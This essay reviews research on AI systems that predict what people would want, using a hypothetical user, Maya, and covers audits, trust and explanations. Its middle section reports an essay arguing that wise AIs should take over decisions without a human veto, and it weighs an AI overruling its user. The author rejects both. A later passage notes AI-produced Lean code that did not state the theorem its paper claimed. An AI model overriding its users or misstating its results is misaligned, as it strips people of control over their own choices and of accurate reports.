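Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a model trained on a patient's records is either unnecessary or unhelpful for predicting what he would want. If the records contain a clear statement of his wishes, the people deciding should read it themselves, because training a model on it loses much of the context they need to judge it, such as when he wrote it, to whom, and whether he was joking. If the records contain no such statement, the model will still produce an answer, but it will fill the gap with patterns from the general population. In Marchegiani's example, it might have picked up a correlation between refusing life support and liking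 Chinese takeaways and horror films. The answer would still sound like the patient, so his family might not notice that it had little to do with him.

Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would find relevant passages in the patient's records, sort them into those for and against the treatment, and quote them word for word with their date, source and context. The family and doctors would then decide what the passages showed.

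The dilemma is a little too simple, because a lot of evidence about a person falls between an explicit statement and a taste for takeaways. For example, Maya replies to her father within minutes and leaves other messages for days. This is evidence about her in particular, although she never wrote it down as a value. Marchegiani counts evidence as individual in the required sense only if it directly reflects the person's own beliefs or commitments, so this cue might not qualify. That may be the right standard for respecting a patient, but such cues could still improve a prediction.

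Developers could test whether a model's predictions are specific to a user by running it with and without that user's records. If it predicts the user's choices equally well without the records, it is treating the user as an average person, even if its explanations sound personal. If it does better with them, the improvement measures how much the records help.

The search tool has a clear advantage when the goal is advice rather than prediction. It would show Maya her thirty cheerful messages about living somewhere new alongside the ones in which she regretted moving. She could judge both, though she would still depend on the tool to find them.

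### A prediction is not a decision

Funer and Hempeler raise a different problem, which would remain even if the predictions were excellent. They set out a widely accepted order of priority for treating patients who can't decide for themselves. Doctors and surrogates should first follow any wishes the patient has expressed, ideally in an advance directive, a document saying what treatment he would want. If there are none, they should work out what he would probably have wanted from his values and past choices. If they know too little to do that, they should do what would be best for him. Both the P4 and the population-based predictor belong to the second step.

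An advance directive takes priority partly because it is better evidence, but Funer and Hempeler, following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, argue that it also takes priority because the patient makes a decision by signing it. Similarly, a poll may predict an election result perfectly, but the winner takes office because people voted.

Earp and colleagues accept that a patient's explicit wishes come first. They defend prediction for the many patients who leave no usable instructions, and note that decades of campaigns to get people to write advance directives have had limited success. One review they cite found no evidence that planning ahead influenced decisions at the end of life. For patients without written instructions, then, a prediction may be better than no guidance.

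Maya has told her AI to accept the job, so she isn't in that position. In medicine, a competent person's present decision takes priority over her advance directive, and both take priority over a forecast of her wishes. The practice closest to what her AI is doing therefore gives it no authority to overrule her. The AI can still offer its forecast as advice, as Rid and Wendler's predictor could inform a discussion.

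### Why nobody can check the answer

Earp and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can fully check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would want. The patient may have left no record of his wishes and can't state them now. If doctors withhold treatment and he dies, he can't confirm that they were right. If he recovers, his answer may differ from the one he would have given before, because the illness may have changed him.

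They propose to keep comparing predictors on hypothetical scenarios, as researchers do with relatives. Researchers could also study people who are about to lose capacity, predict their wishes from older data, and compare the predictions with what those people say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. Both methods are sensible, but they measure whether a model can predict what people say about an imagined illness, and people may say something different in a real one.

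The philosopher Ben Schwan raised a further difficulty by asking whether the P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits his values. Earp and colleagues favor the one that fits his values, so they think the prediction should not reflect irrational fears, weakness of will or passing moods. For example, they don't think doctors should withhold a drip from an unconscious patient just because he always refused injections out of a morbid fear of needles.

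This turns the P4 from a predictor of present preferences into a predictor of idealised ones, so comparing its predictions with what patients say they want no longer shows how well it works. Suppose the man with the fear of needles says in a survey that he would refuse the drip, and the P4 predicts that he would want it. The test would count this as an error, although the P4 did what its designers intended. But if the designers could excuse any mismatch by saying that the prediction reflected the patient's deeper values, no result could count against the model. They would need separate evidence of those values, such as the man saying, on a calm day, that he wishes he could get over his fear.

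Whenever Maya disagreed with her AI, the company could make the same excuse, saying that the AI was predicting what she would want on reflection and that she hadn't reflected enough.

### People who can still answer

Researchers can test predictions more thoroughly on healthy people, who can answer many questions and answer them again later. Earp and colleagues, in support of the P4, cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind, in which 1,052 people each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The conversations covered subjects from childhood memories to immigration policy. A language model then used each transcript to answer questions as that person, including questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. The simulations matched people's answers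 about 85% as well as they matched their own earlier answers.

The 85% is an impressive result from one conversation, but it is a ratio of the simulation's accuracy to people's own consistency when they answered again two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, a simulation that did 85% as well would match 68% of them. Earp and colleagues write that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates manage, but the surrogates' figure of 68% is a plain percentage of correct answers, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 85%. The questions were different too, and a survey question with five possible answers is harder to guess than a yes-or-no question about resuscitation.

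Marchegiani has other doubts about using this study to support the P4. Park's team put each interview into the model's prompt, whereas the P4 would train the model on a person's records. Marchegiani expects training to give worse results than putting the text in the prompt, and points out that years of emails wouldn't fit in a prompt. This is a problem for the P4 as Earp and colleagues first described it, but less of one for a personal AI that can search a user's mail and read only the relevant parts.

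The retest also matters for claims about reflection, because people who change an answer within two weeks may have reconsidered the question, or may have been unsure and picked differently the second time. A model that perfectly predicted what Maya would say today would miss these changes. To predict what she would say in a month, it would have to tell a considered change of mind from a random one.

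Medical choices seem harder to predict from a few examples. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Tina Cheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between treatments and asked it to predict others. Its average accuracy in the main experiment was 70.5%. In a separate experiment, it scored 53% after seeing five choices, hardly better than chance, and 64% after seeing ten, with little improvement after that. It was more accurate when the two treatments differed more clearly, but predictions are least needed in those cases.

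*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, appears to come from the same project. It describes 50 artificial patients, constructed from real patients' choices about cancer care, who each answered 48 questions that traded off survival, health limitations and cost. A follow-up on kidney transplants, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, notes that the accuracy of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences, and that it was unclear whether a model could predict the choices of individuals who differed. GPT-4 may mostly have learned that patients prefer longer survival and lower costs. Newer models may need fewer examples than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but researchers would still need to show that these models had learned how one patient differs from another.

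*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a 2026 working paper, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories that differed in things like income, longivity and working conditions. Each chose the life they would prefer for themselves. Although the model had no information about the individual, its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

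The model could beat a human stranger at this just by having a good sense of what is popular, even if it doesn't understand people better than they understand each other. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first of two lives. A model that always picks the more popular life will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because either of them may be in the minority. It might be worth telling Maya that most people would choose the life near their father, but her AI shouldn't present that as something it has learned about her.

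In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 workshop participants each trained an AI agent to represent them in decisions about future medical care. They agreed with their agents 86.7% of the time. The group was small, and this figure may overstate how well the agents predicted what people wanted. People who read a well-worded answer may decide that it is what they think, particularly if they have just spent an hour teaching the agent.

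Several P4 researchers work at the National University of Singapore, whose project page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, cites this result. The page describes a "patient co-pilot" that differs somewhat from the original proposal. It learns from a person's responses to scenarios, shows which values lie behind each recommendation and points out where those values conflict. Someone who uses it while well could correct it, and the corrections would be their own decisions. This would partly answer Funer and Hempeler, who would prefer AI to help people state their wishes than to predict them later.

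### Predicting what people think after more time

None of these experiments tests a prediction like the one Maya's AI makes. They compare a model's output with people's current answers, or with answers they gave two weeks apart, and nobody asked the participants to reflect in between. A test of reflective predictions needs at least two answers from the same person, one before and one after serious thought.

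Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to build a dataset of this kind in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Considered judgements are harder to collect than quick reactions because each one may take someone hours. The team hoped that a model could learn how the two are related from many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and then predict slow judgements it hadn't seen.

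More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements on two tasks. In the first, they estimated, without looking anything up, whether a quantity was above or below a given number, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next 60 seconds, and then had another three minutes to give a final answer. In the second task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30 seconds, 90 seconds, and six minutes.

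The models had to predict each person's final probability, whether or not it was correct. Evans and colleagues scored them by squaring the gap between prediction and answer, so if a model predicted 70% and the person said 90%, the error was 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The average errors included these:

| How the prediction was made | Estimation | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| **Always predict 50%** | 0.138 | 0.137 |
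| **Best trained model** | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| **Predict full confidence in the correct answer** | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| **Predict people's average confidence, given the correct answer** | 0.111 | 0.112 |

Compared with always predicting 50%, the best trained model reduced the error by about 29% on the estimation task but by only about 10% on politics. It pooled everyone's answers to the same question, without using any information about who was answering or what the question said.

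The third row may be the most useful for thinking about Maya. A predictor that had every correct answer, and predicted that people would reach it with full confidence, did much worse than one that always predicted 50%. People who think for longer often remain unsure, and some end up confidently wrong. So even if Maya's AI could identify the best choice for her, that wouldn't show that she would arrive at it after a month.

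Evans and colleagues said the dataset had disappointed them. People's slow answers were more accurate than their quick ones, but by less than the team had expected. The team also couldn't distinguish real differences between people from noise, partly because many participants answered only a few questions. The models of the time couldn't learn which questions people would find hard from fewer than 2,500 questions in each task. Today's language models would probably be much better at judging the questions, but they couldn't make up for participants who answered five questions each or barely changed their minds.

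The "slow" judgements also took only four to eight minutes, which is enough time to work out the weight of a whale but not to find out whether living far from a sick parent is bearable. Both tasks also had correct answers, so more thinking could bring people's judgements closer to them. Evans and colleagues didn't think the method required correct answers. They started a third task in which researchers judged how useful a paper would be for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

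The evidence is more encouraging on the separate question of whether people benefit when recommendations aim at something other than their immediate choices. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders that served either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones, meaning what they wanted to want. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, those whose recommendations followed their ideal preferences clicked somewhat less often, but they felt better off and were more likely to feel that their time had been well spent.

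This supports the idea that clicks are a poor guide to what people want from a recommender, but it doesn't show that the system could predict what they would want after reflection. Someone can wish today that she watched more documentaries, then decide after a month's thought that she is tired in the evenings and comedies are fine. The stakes were also low, since people can ignore a recommendation they dislike. Whether people feel good about how they spent their time is a reasonable measure of success for an evening's viewing, but it would be a poor measure of whether Maya should have moved.

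A personal AI could collect much better data than Evans and colleagues had, because it sees the same person make many decisions. When Maya was considering a holiday or an expensive course, it could record her first reaction, predict what she would think in two weeks, and hide the forecast until she had decided, so that it couldn't influence her. The AI should also record two forecasts for comparison, one for an average user and one that assumes Maya keeps her first view. If its own forecasts were more accurate than both, that would be evidence that it can predict how she changes her mind.

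After a year the AI might have forty such forecasts, but most would be about purchases and trips, because people rarely get job offers in other cities. If Maya usually loses interest in expensive things after a week, the AI could learn to predict that quite well and still be unable to predict whether she would lose interest in a new career.

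## When is it reasonable to trust a recommendation one cannot follow?

People often act on advice whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient takes tablets without knowing how they work, and a driver lets a mechanic replace a part she has never heard of. Maya could treat her AI's advice the same way, especially if its forecasts of her other decisions had usually come true. Whether that would be reasonable depends on where her trust comes from and whether the AI's record is evidence about a decision as big as this one.

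### Warranted and blind trust

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trusting an AI as believing that it will keep a particular commitment and being willing to bear the risk that it won't. They call the commitment a contract and want people to state it explicitly, because an AI may be able to keep one contract but not another. Maya might rightly trust her AI to ask before it sends messages but have no grounds for trusting its predictions of what she would want in a month.

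On this account, trust is warranted if the AI's ability to keep the contract causes it. Suppose someone trusts a program's predictions because it has a polished interface. That trust isn't warranted, even if the predictions are good, because it would survive if the developer secretly made them worse. Jacovi and colleagues turn this idea into an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again.

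The developer of Maya's AI could run the experiment on her if she agreed in advance. For a few weeks, the AI would sometimes show her forecasts it had made for a stranger. If she found these as convincing as the ones made for her, her trust would be blind, and might come from the AI's warm tone or from its remembering her father's birthday.

Warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. A user can base her trust on the reasoning only if she understands how the system really reaches its conclusions and that process matches her idea of good reasoning. She doesn't need every detail. A patient may trust a doctor who cites respected studies, even if she couldn't follow them herself. Maya might similarly insist that her friends' salaries shouldn't affect the forecast, and an auditor could check that they don't. But if the forecast comes from a thousand weak cues, she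 probably has no idea what good reasoning from them would look like, so most of her trust would have to come from the AI's behaviour.

Evidence about behaviour includes test results, the system's record in use and the opinions of experts who have examined it. Jacovi and colleagues say that this kind of trust is essentially trust in the evaluation. The evaluation has to test the system on cases like those where the user will rely on it, and passing has to show that the system can keep the contract. A high score on Maya's holiday plans would be weak evidence of how well the system can advise her on the job offer.

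### Choosing whom to believe

The philosopher John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert necessarily blind, because she lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies in *Experts* (2001) that she may still have reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. He lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with them, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

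Suppose Maya's sister thinks Maya should take the job. Maya could have her sister debate the AI. Goldman thinks a novice who can't judge the arguments can still learn something if one side rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of expertise, since well-coached witnesses have both. A language model can produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds, so Maya should give its performance in a debate very little weight.

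Maya could also ask a second AI. If each AI is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, then agreement between them raises the chance that they are right to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. But if the second AI repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. Goldman shows that a second opinion adds something only if its source is more likely to agree with the first expert when that expert is right than when that expert is wrong. A thousand followers who believe whatever a guru says therefore add nothing to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle isn't true in general. For example, a follower who chose her guru carefully may be some evidence that the guru is worth hearing. That exception doesn't help Maya much if both assistants were trained on similar text and read the same two years of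 her messages, because both could mistake three bad weeks for a settled dislike of moving.

Interests are easier for an outsider to look into. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If the company behind Maya's AI earned a fee whenever a user accepted a job through a partner, she would have reason to discount advice to accept. Her AI's advice to decline would be slightly more credible because it went against the company's interest.

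Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A novice can therefore confirm that an astronomer has a special ability without learning any astronomy. Some of the AI's forecasts can be checked in the same way. Maya can't tell today what she will think of an expensive course in two weeks, but she will know then. Other predictions can never be checked this way, because she won't find out what she would have wanted with full information, or how the life she turned down would have gone.

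Maya also differs from an ordinary novice because the issue is her own life. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing an issue oneself and assessing the people who testify about it, and notes that the first is very unpromising when the experts' training gives them a large advantage. The AI may be better at spotting patterns in Maya's messages, but she knows things about her regret that she never wrote down, so she has less reason to defer to the AI than to an astronomer.

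### Reliability without explanation

Some medical ethicists argue that a good enough record makes explanation unnecessary. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. Good evidence that it worked was enough to justify prescribing it. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as a consistency argument, because it implies that people should judge medical AI by the same standards of evidence as other treatments.

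Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add that explanations don't remove the need for trust. A tool that shows how a black box works is itself a program, and a doctor who relies on it has to trust that it is accurate. They would rather establish that the black box is reliable, using evidence such as comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether a result merely reflects a quirk of the model, the history of similar systems, and expert judgement. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses passes these tests, a doctor can justifiably believe its answer without knowing how the program reached it.

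That argument justifies belief but not action, as Durán and Jongsma themselves insist. They describe an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. For the baby's safety, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the estimate, so its accuracy doesn't settle which of them is right. Similarly, Maya could believe that she would decline the job after a month and still have to decide whether to act on that tonight. She might prefer to take the job and find out for herself.

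*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) replies that belief and action can't always be separated so cleanly. An algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy may rely on a built-in judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. If nobody can inspect the algorithm, the patient can't tell whether she shares that judgement. The objection is even stronger for a personal AI, because its forecast depends on somebody's choice of what counts as good reflection. Maya can't accept the forecast as a plain fact and add her values afterwards, because the forecast already contains judgements about which of her values matter.

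Véliz and colleagues also point out that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, an algorithm learns that patients from one postcode tend to have more serious cancers, because of a toxic factory there. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep overestimating how serious those patients' cancers are. Some patients could then have unnecessary surgery, and the mistake is hard to detect because nobody knows which tumours would have stayed harmless. An AI's reliability is less stable than aspirin's, because developers update models and users change. For example, Maya's AI might have learned how she made decisions before her father fell ill.

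*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* also argues against relying on accuracy alone, but on the grounds that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a system's behaviour and work more accurately with it. This is compatible with London's view, since the explanations would then be justified by better results.

The comparison with aspirin works only where someone can observe the result. A patient can say whether her headache has gone, and researchers can compare her with patients who took a placebo. To test a forecast of what users would want on reflection, researchers would need to record what people actually want after reflecting, and almost nobody has done this.

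### The case for handing decisions over

A bolder proposal is that sufficiently wise AIs should make important decisions instead of only giving advice. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought. The essay concerns decisions on the scale of civilisation, such as how to use resources in space and how to treat digital minds. The AIs would have to be willing to revise their values in response to moral argument.

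Bentham's Bulldog expects such AIs to surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Developers can aim directly at compassion and honesty, whereas evolution didn't design people to be good. Nearly all past societies committed grave wrongs that seemed normal to them, and it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Advice alone wouldn't fix this, because people often ignore moral conclusions they accept. Many who decide that eating meat is wrong, for example, keep eating it. The errors that remain after people have taken all the advice they are willing to take will also tend to be the ones they are most reluctant to correct.

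The essay's argument against a human veto is the one most relevant to a personal AI. If an AI makes better decisions than people, it should usually be right when they disagree, so letting people overrule it would make things worse. Giving "a rank amateur veto power" over Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve his chess. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to idealised preferences. You have a reason not to drink from a poisoned glass even if you don't know it's poisoned, because you wouldn't drink from it if you knew. Similarly, if you know that reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you already have a reason to pursue it.

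The essay says that before a handover, there should be strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, have stable preferences, are good at philosophy and don't want to lock in their present values. They should first have made good decisions at lower stakes, such as in running a company, and people should have spent a period consulting them on major decisions. An early handover should be reversible.

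The argument is weakest on how anyone would confirm that these conditions hold. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing philosophical ability by surveying philosophers and building benchmarks. Once people were assured of the AI's ability, they would ask it whether its conclusions are objectively right or just its own opinions. But philosophers disagree about the questions the AI would be settling, and they would probably be least able to judge its most surprising answers. To guard against power grabs, the essay suggests requiring leading models from several companies to agree on a plan. That would help if a company built its own interests into its model, but models that learned from similar data could still share an unintended error.

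The chess comparison also assumes a shared goal and a track record, which are the hardest things to establish in Maya's case. Carlsen and the amateur both want to win, and thousands of recorded games show that Carlsen is better at it. Maya and her AI have no such record of her major life decisions, and she may care about making the decision herself as well as about the outcome. The poisoned glass example supports trust because a laboratory could test the drink.

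The essay also gives little support for a personal AI overruling its user. It proposes a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system, where most of what they care about happens, while AIs direct the use of distant resources. Maya's choice of where to live is clearly among the things people would control.

### What an overall accuracy figure hides

Part of the argument against a veto is simple arithmetic, and the arithmetic is worth doing. In an invented example, Maya makes 100 decisions, each between two options. A choice is right if it matches what she would choose after full reflection. The AI is right in 85 cases and her first choice is right in 80, and their errors are independent. The cases then divide as follows:

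| | **Her first choice is right** | **Her first choice is wrong** |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | 68 | 17 |
| **The AI is wrong** | 12 | 3 |

With only two options, Maya and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens in 17 + 12 = 29 cases. The AI is right in 17 of these, or about 59%. So when Maya is deciding whether to defer to the AI, the relevant figure is 59%, even though a company could truthfully advertise the AI's overall accuracy of 85%.

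Bentham's Bulldog is therefore correct that the better decision-maker will be right in most disagreements, at least when there are two options. But "most" may mean only slightly more than half. If the AI overruled Maya every time they disagreed, it would change 29 of her decisions, 17 rightly and 12 wrongly, so she would get only five more right overall. In the 12 wrong cases, it would replace a choice she would have stood by with one she would have rejected. If being wrongly overruled harms her more than about 1.4 times as much as being rightly overruled helps her (17 ÷ 12), she would be better off keeping her first choices.

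The 59% figure assumes that Maya's errors and the AI's are independent. If they tended to go wrong in the same cases, they would disagree less often, and the AI would be right in a larger share of the disagreements. For example, with the same overall accuracies and only 15 disagreements, the AI would be right in 10 of them, or 67%. A developer should therefore measure how often the AI is right when the two disagree, instead of calculating it from their overall accuracies.

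An average can also hide poor performance on important decisions. Suppose 90 of the 100 decisions are everyday ones, such as which train to take, and the AI gets 81 of them right. The other ten are about careers, money and family, and it gets only four right. Its overall accuracy is still 85%, but its accuracy on the ten decisions that matter most is 40%, which is worse than Maya could expect from tossing a coin.

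### Auditing by reflection

Maya could measure the AI's error rate directly with an audit. The AI would store each recommendation and its argument where she couldn't see them. A random draw that neither she nor the company controlled would select some of the decisions. She would reflect fully on each one, under conditions she had chosen beforehand, and write down her verdict before reading what the AI had recommended and why.

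The order matters because a persuasive argument could produce the agreement that the audit is supposed to measure. The decisions have to be drawn at random because otherwise the company could pick easy ones, or Maya could pick ones where she already suspected the AI was wrong.

Suppose she completes 60 audits and the AI's recommendation matches her verdict every time. If the AI's true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, and it would be even lower at higher error rates. She can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. A single disagreement would raise that limit to nearly 8%. The AI from the previous example, which was right 85% of the time, would have about one chance in 17,000 of matching her verdict in all 60.

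Even a run with no errors gives Maya less evidence about disagreements. If only six of the 60 recommendations went against her first choice, she has six tests of whether to believe the AI when it contradicts her. Six successes out of six are compatible with an error rate of up to about 39%. She would learn more by drawing extra audits from cases where her first choice differs from the AI's stored recommendation, with someone else making the draw so that she didn't know which cases they were.

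The calculation also assumes that the 60 cases are independent and that the system stays the same. Sixty decisions from one unhappy spring would be closer to a single test than to 60 separate ones. If the company replaces the underlying model, or Maya's life changes as much as it did when her father became ill, the old audits become much weaker evidence.

The biggest practical obstacle is time. Reflecting for a month on each of 60 major decisions would take five years, and nobody can think seriously about that many at once. Maya would probably end up auditing decisions that needed only an evening's thought.

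### Beyond the cases anyone can audit

The clean run of audits would then be evidence only about decisions that take an evening. One AI might have a good model of how Maya weighs her father against her career, while another has learned only that she loses interest in expensive things after a few days and otherwise sticks to her first choice. They might give identical advice on coats, courses and holidays, and both would pass the audits. But they could give opposite advice about the job offer, and the audits wouldn't show which of the two AIs she had.

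Auditing more easy cases wouldn't help with the hard ones. Six hundred audits of small purchases that found no errors would lower the upper limit on their error rate to about 0.5%, but leave the error rate for career moves as uncertain as before. The same problem affects Bentham's Bulldog's condition that AIs should first prove themselves at lower stakes. Running a company well is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't test judgement on questions that never come up in a company.

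Maya could extend the audits gradually, from decisions that need a night's sleep to ones that need a week and then a month. If the AI matched her verdict 98% of the time after a night, 93% after a week and 85% after a month, she would have reason to expect lower accuracy on decisions that need a year. Level accuracy would be encouraging, but it might still fall suddenly once reflection began to change her values rather than refine them.

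Nobody can audit the most distant extrapolations. Yudkowsky's long-distance wishes would be incomprehensible to the present person. Maya could judge such a wish only after going through the changes that separate her from the self who holds it, and by then the AI's advice would have come too late. As recommendations go further beyond what she could work out for herself, she would need more evidence of reliability, but less of it can exist.

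Even Maya's verdict after a month of reflection would only approximate her ideal one. She would still lack some of the facts, and she might be tired or influenced by whoever she had talked to most. Suppose the AI differs from her verdict after a month in 5% of two-option decisions, and that verdict differs from her ideal one in 10%. The AI could then differ from the ideal in anything from 5% to 15% of decisions, depending on how often both differences occur in the same decision. An audit can estimate the 5%, but nobody can measure the 10% because no one has access to the ideal verdict.

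A disagreement in an audit doesn't prove the AI wrong about what the user would ideally want, but the audit would be pointless if the company could dismiss every disagreement on those grounds. It is safer for the contract to promise something the user can observe, such as that the AI predicts what she concludes after a month. This promises less than knowing what she would ideally want, but she could check whether it is true.

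### Why mathematics is different

In mathematics, people now accept some conclusions from AI that nobody has followed step by step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in the subject, found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, far too many for a person to check. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. The day after the announcement, the organisation that develops Lean said it had "full confidence" in the proof.

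A formal proof from an AI is close to an ideal case of warranted trust without understanding. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If the AI had made a mistake, the kernel, the program that checks the proof, should have rejected it. Confidence in the result therefore depends on whether the proof is correct, not on the AI's record, fluency or motives. Several programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel, which are unlikely to share a bug.

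People still have to check that the computer proved the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. But the example is stated for natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a similar mismatch in the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, where the Lean code seems to contain a valid proof, but a different one from the paper's.

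Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* reports that the Riemann proof passed this test too. Its statement uses a one-line definition that was already in Lean's shared library and that Alpöge didn't write. A mathematician can read that line to know what the computer has proved, without having to read all 17 million lines.

No proof checker can verify what Maya would want on reflection. Nobody can formally define what it means for her to want something on reflection, since philosophers disagree about the conditions and Maya may not have settled on any herself. There are also no axioms about her from which a proof could start. Suppose a developer defined her considered choice as whatever the model outputs after simulating 30 days of thought. A checker could confirm that the AI had run the simulation as specified, but not that the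 output matches what Maya would want on reflection.

A proof checker could still help Maya by verifying that the software around the model enforces certain rules. Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify that software works as its designers intend, and a rule such as "No message leaves this account without the user's approval" is precise enough to check this way. Such a proof wouldn't make the AI's forecast more accurate, but Maya could rely on the rule even if the forecast was wrong.

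## Do explanations improve the user's judgement or only win agreement?

Requiring Maya's approval before any message leaves her account protects her only if she approves the right ones. She will usually decide after reading the AI's explanation, so it matters whether explanations help people notice bad advice or just make them more willing to accept it. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly on small tasks with known answers.

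### When explanations only raise agreement

In early studies, people who had an AI that explained itself did better than people working alone, but the AI was much more accurate than the people, who would have done better still by copying it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

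On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, reached 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception. Explanations there seemed to help when the AI was wrong, though most of its mistakes on those reviews were easy for people to spot.

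Explanations written by language models can also increase overreliance, which means accepting a recommendation that is wrong. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to guess whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student had passed a course. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read the neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and further analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive style raised reliance less, perhaps because readers noticed that it was trying to persuade them. The experiment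 suggests that the calm, factual tone most designers would probably give Maya's AI does not protect users from overreliance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an explanation separately from the effect of the answer. In the first study, 27 people tried visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation. So if Maya feels surer after reading three paragraphs about her father, she may not have judged the advice any better.

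### When people can check the explanation

Explanations seem to help when checking them is much easier than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) showed this with mazes. A simulated AI told people which exit to take and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

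The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, 50 squares by 50, because tracing a line is far less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same route, but people had to map each word onto the maze, and they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, so overreliance isn't inevitable.

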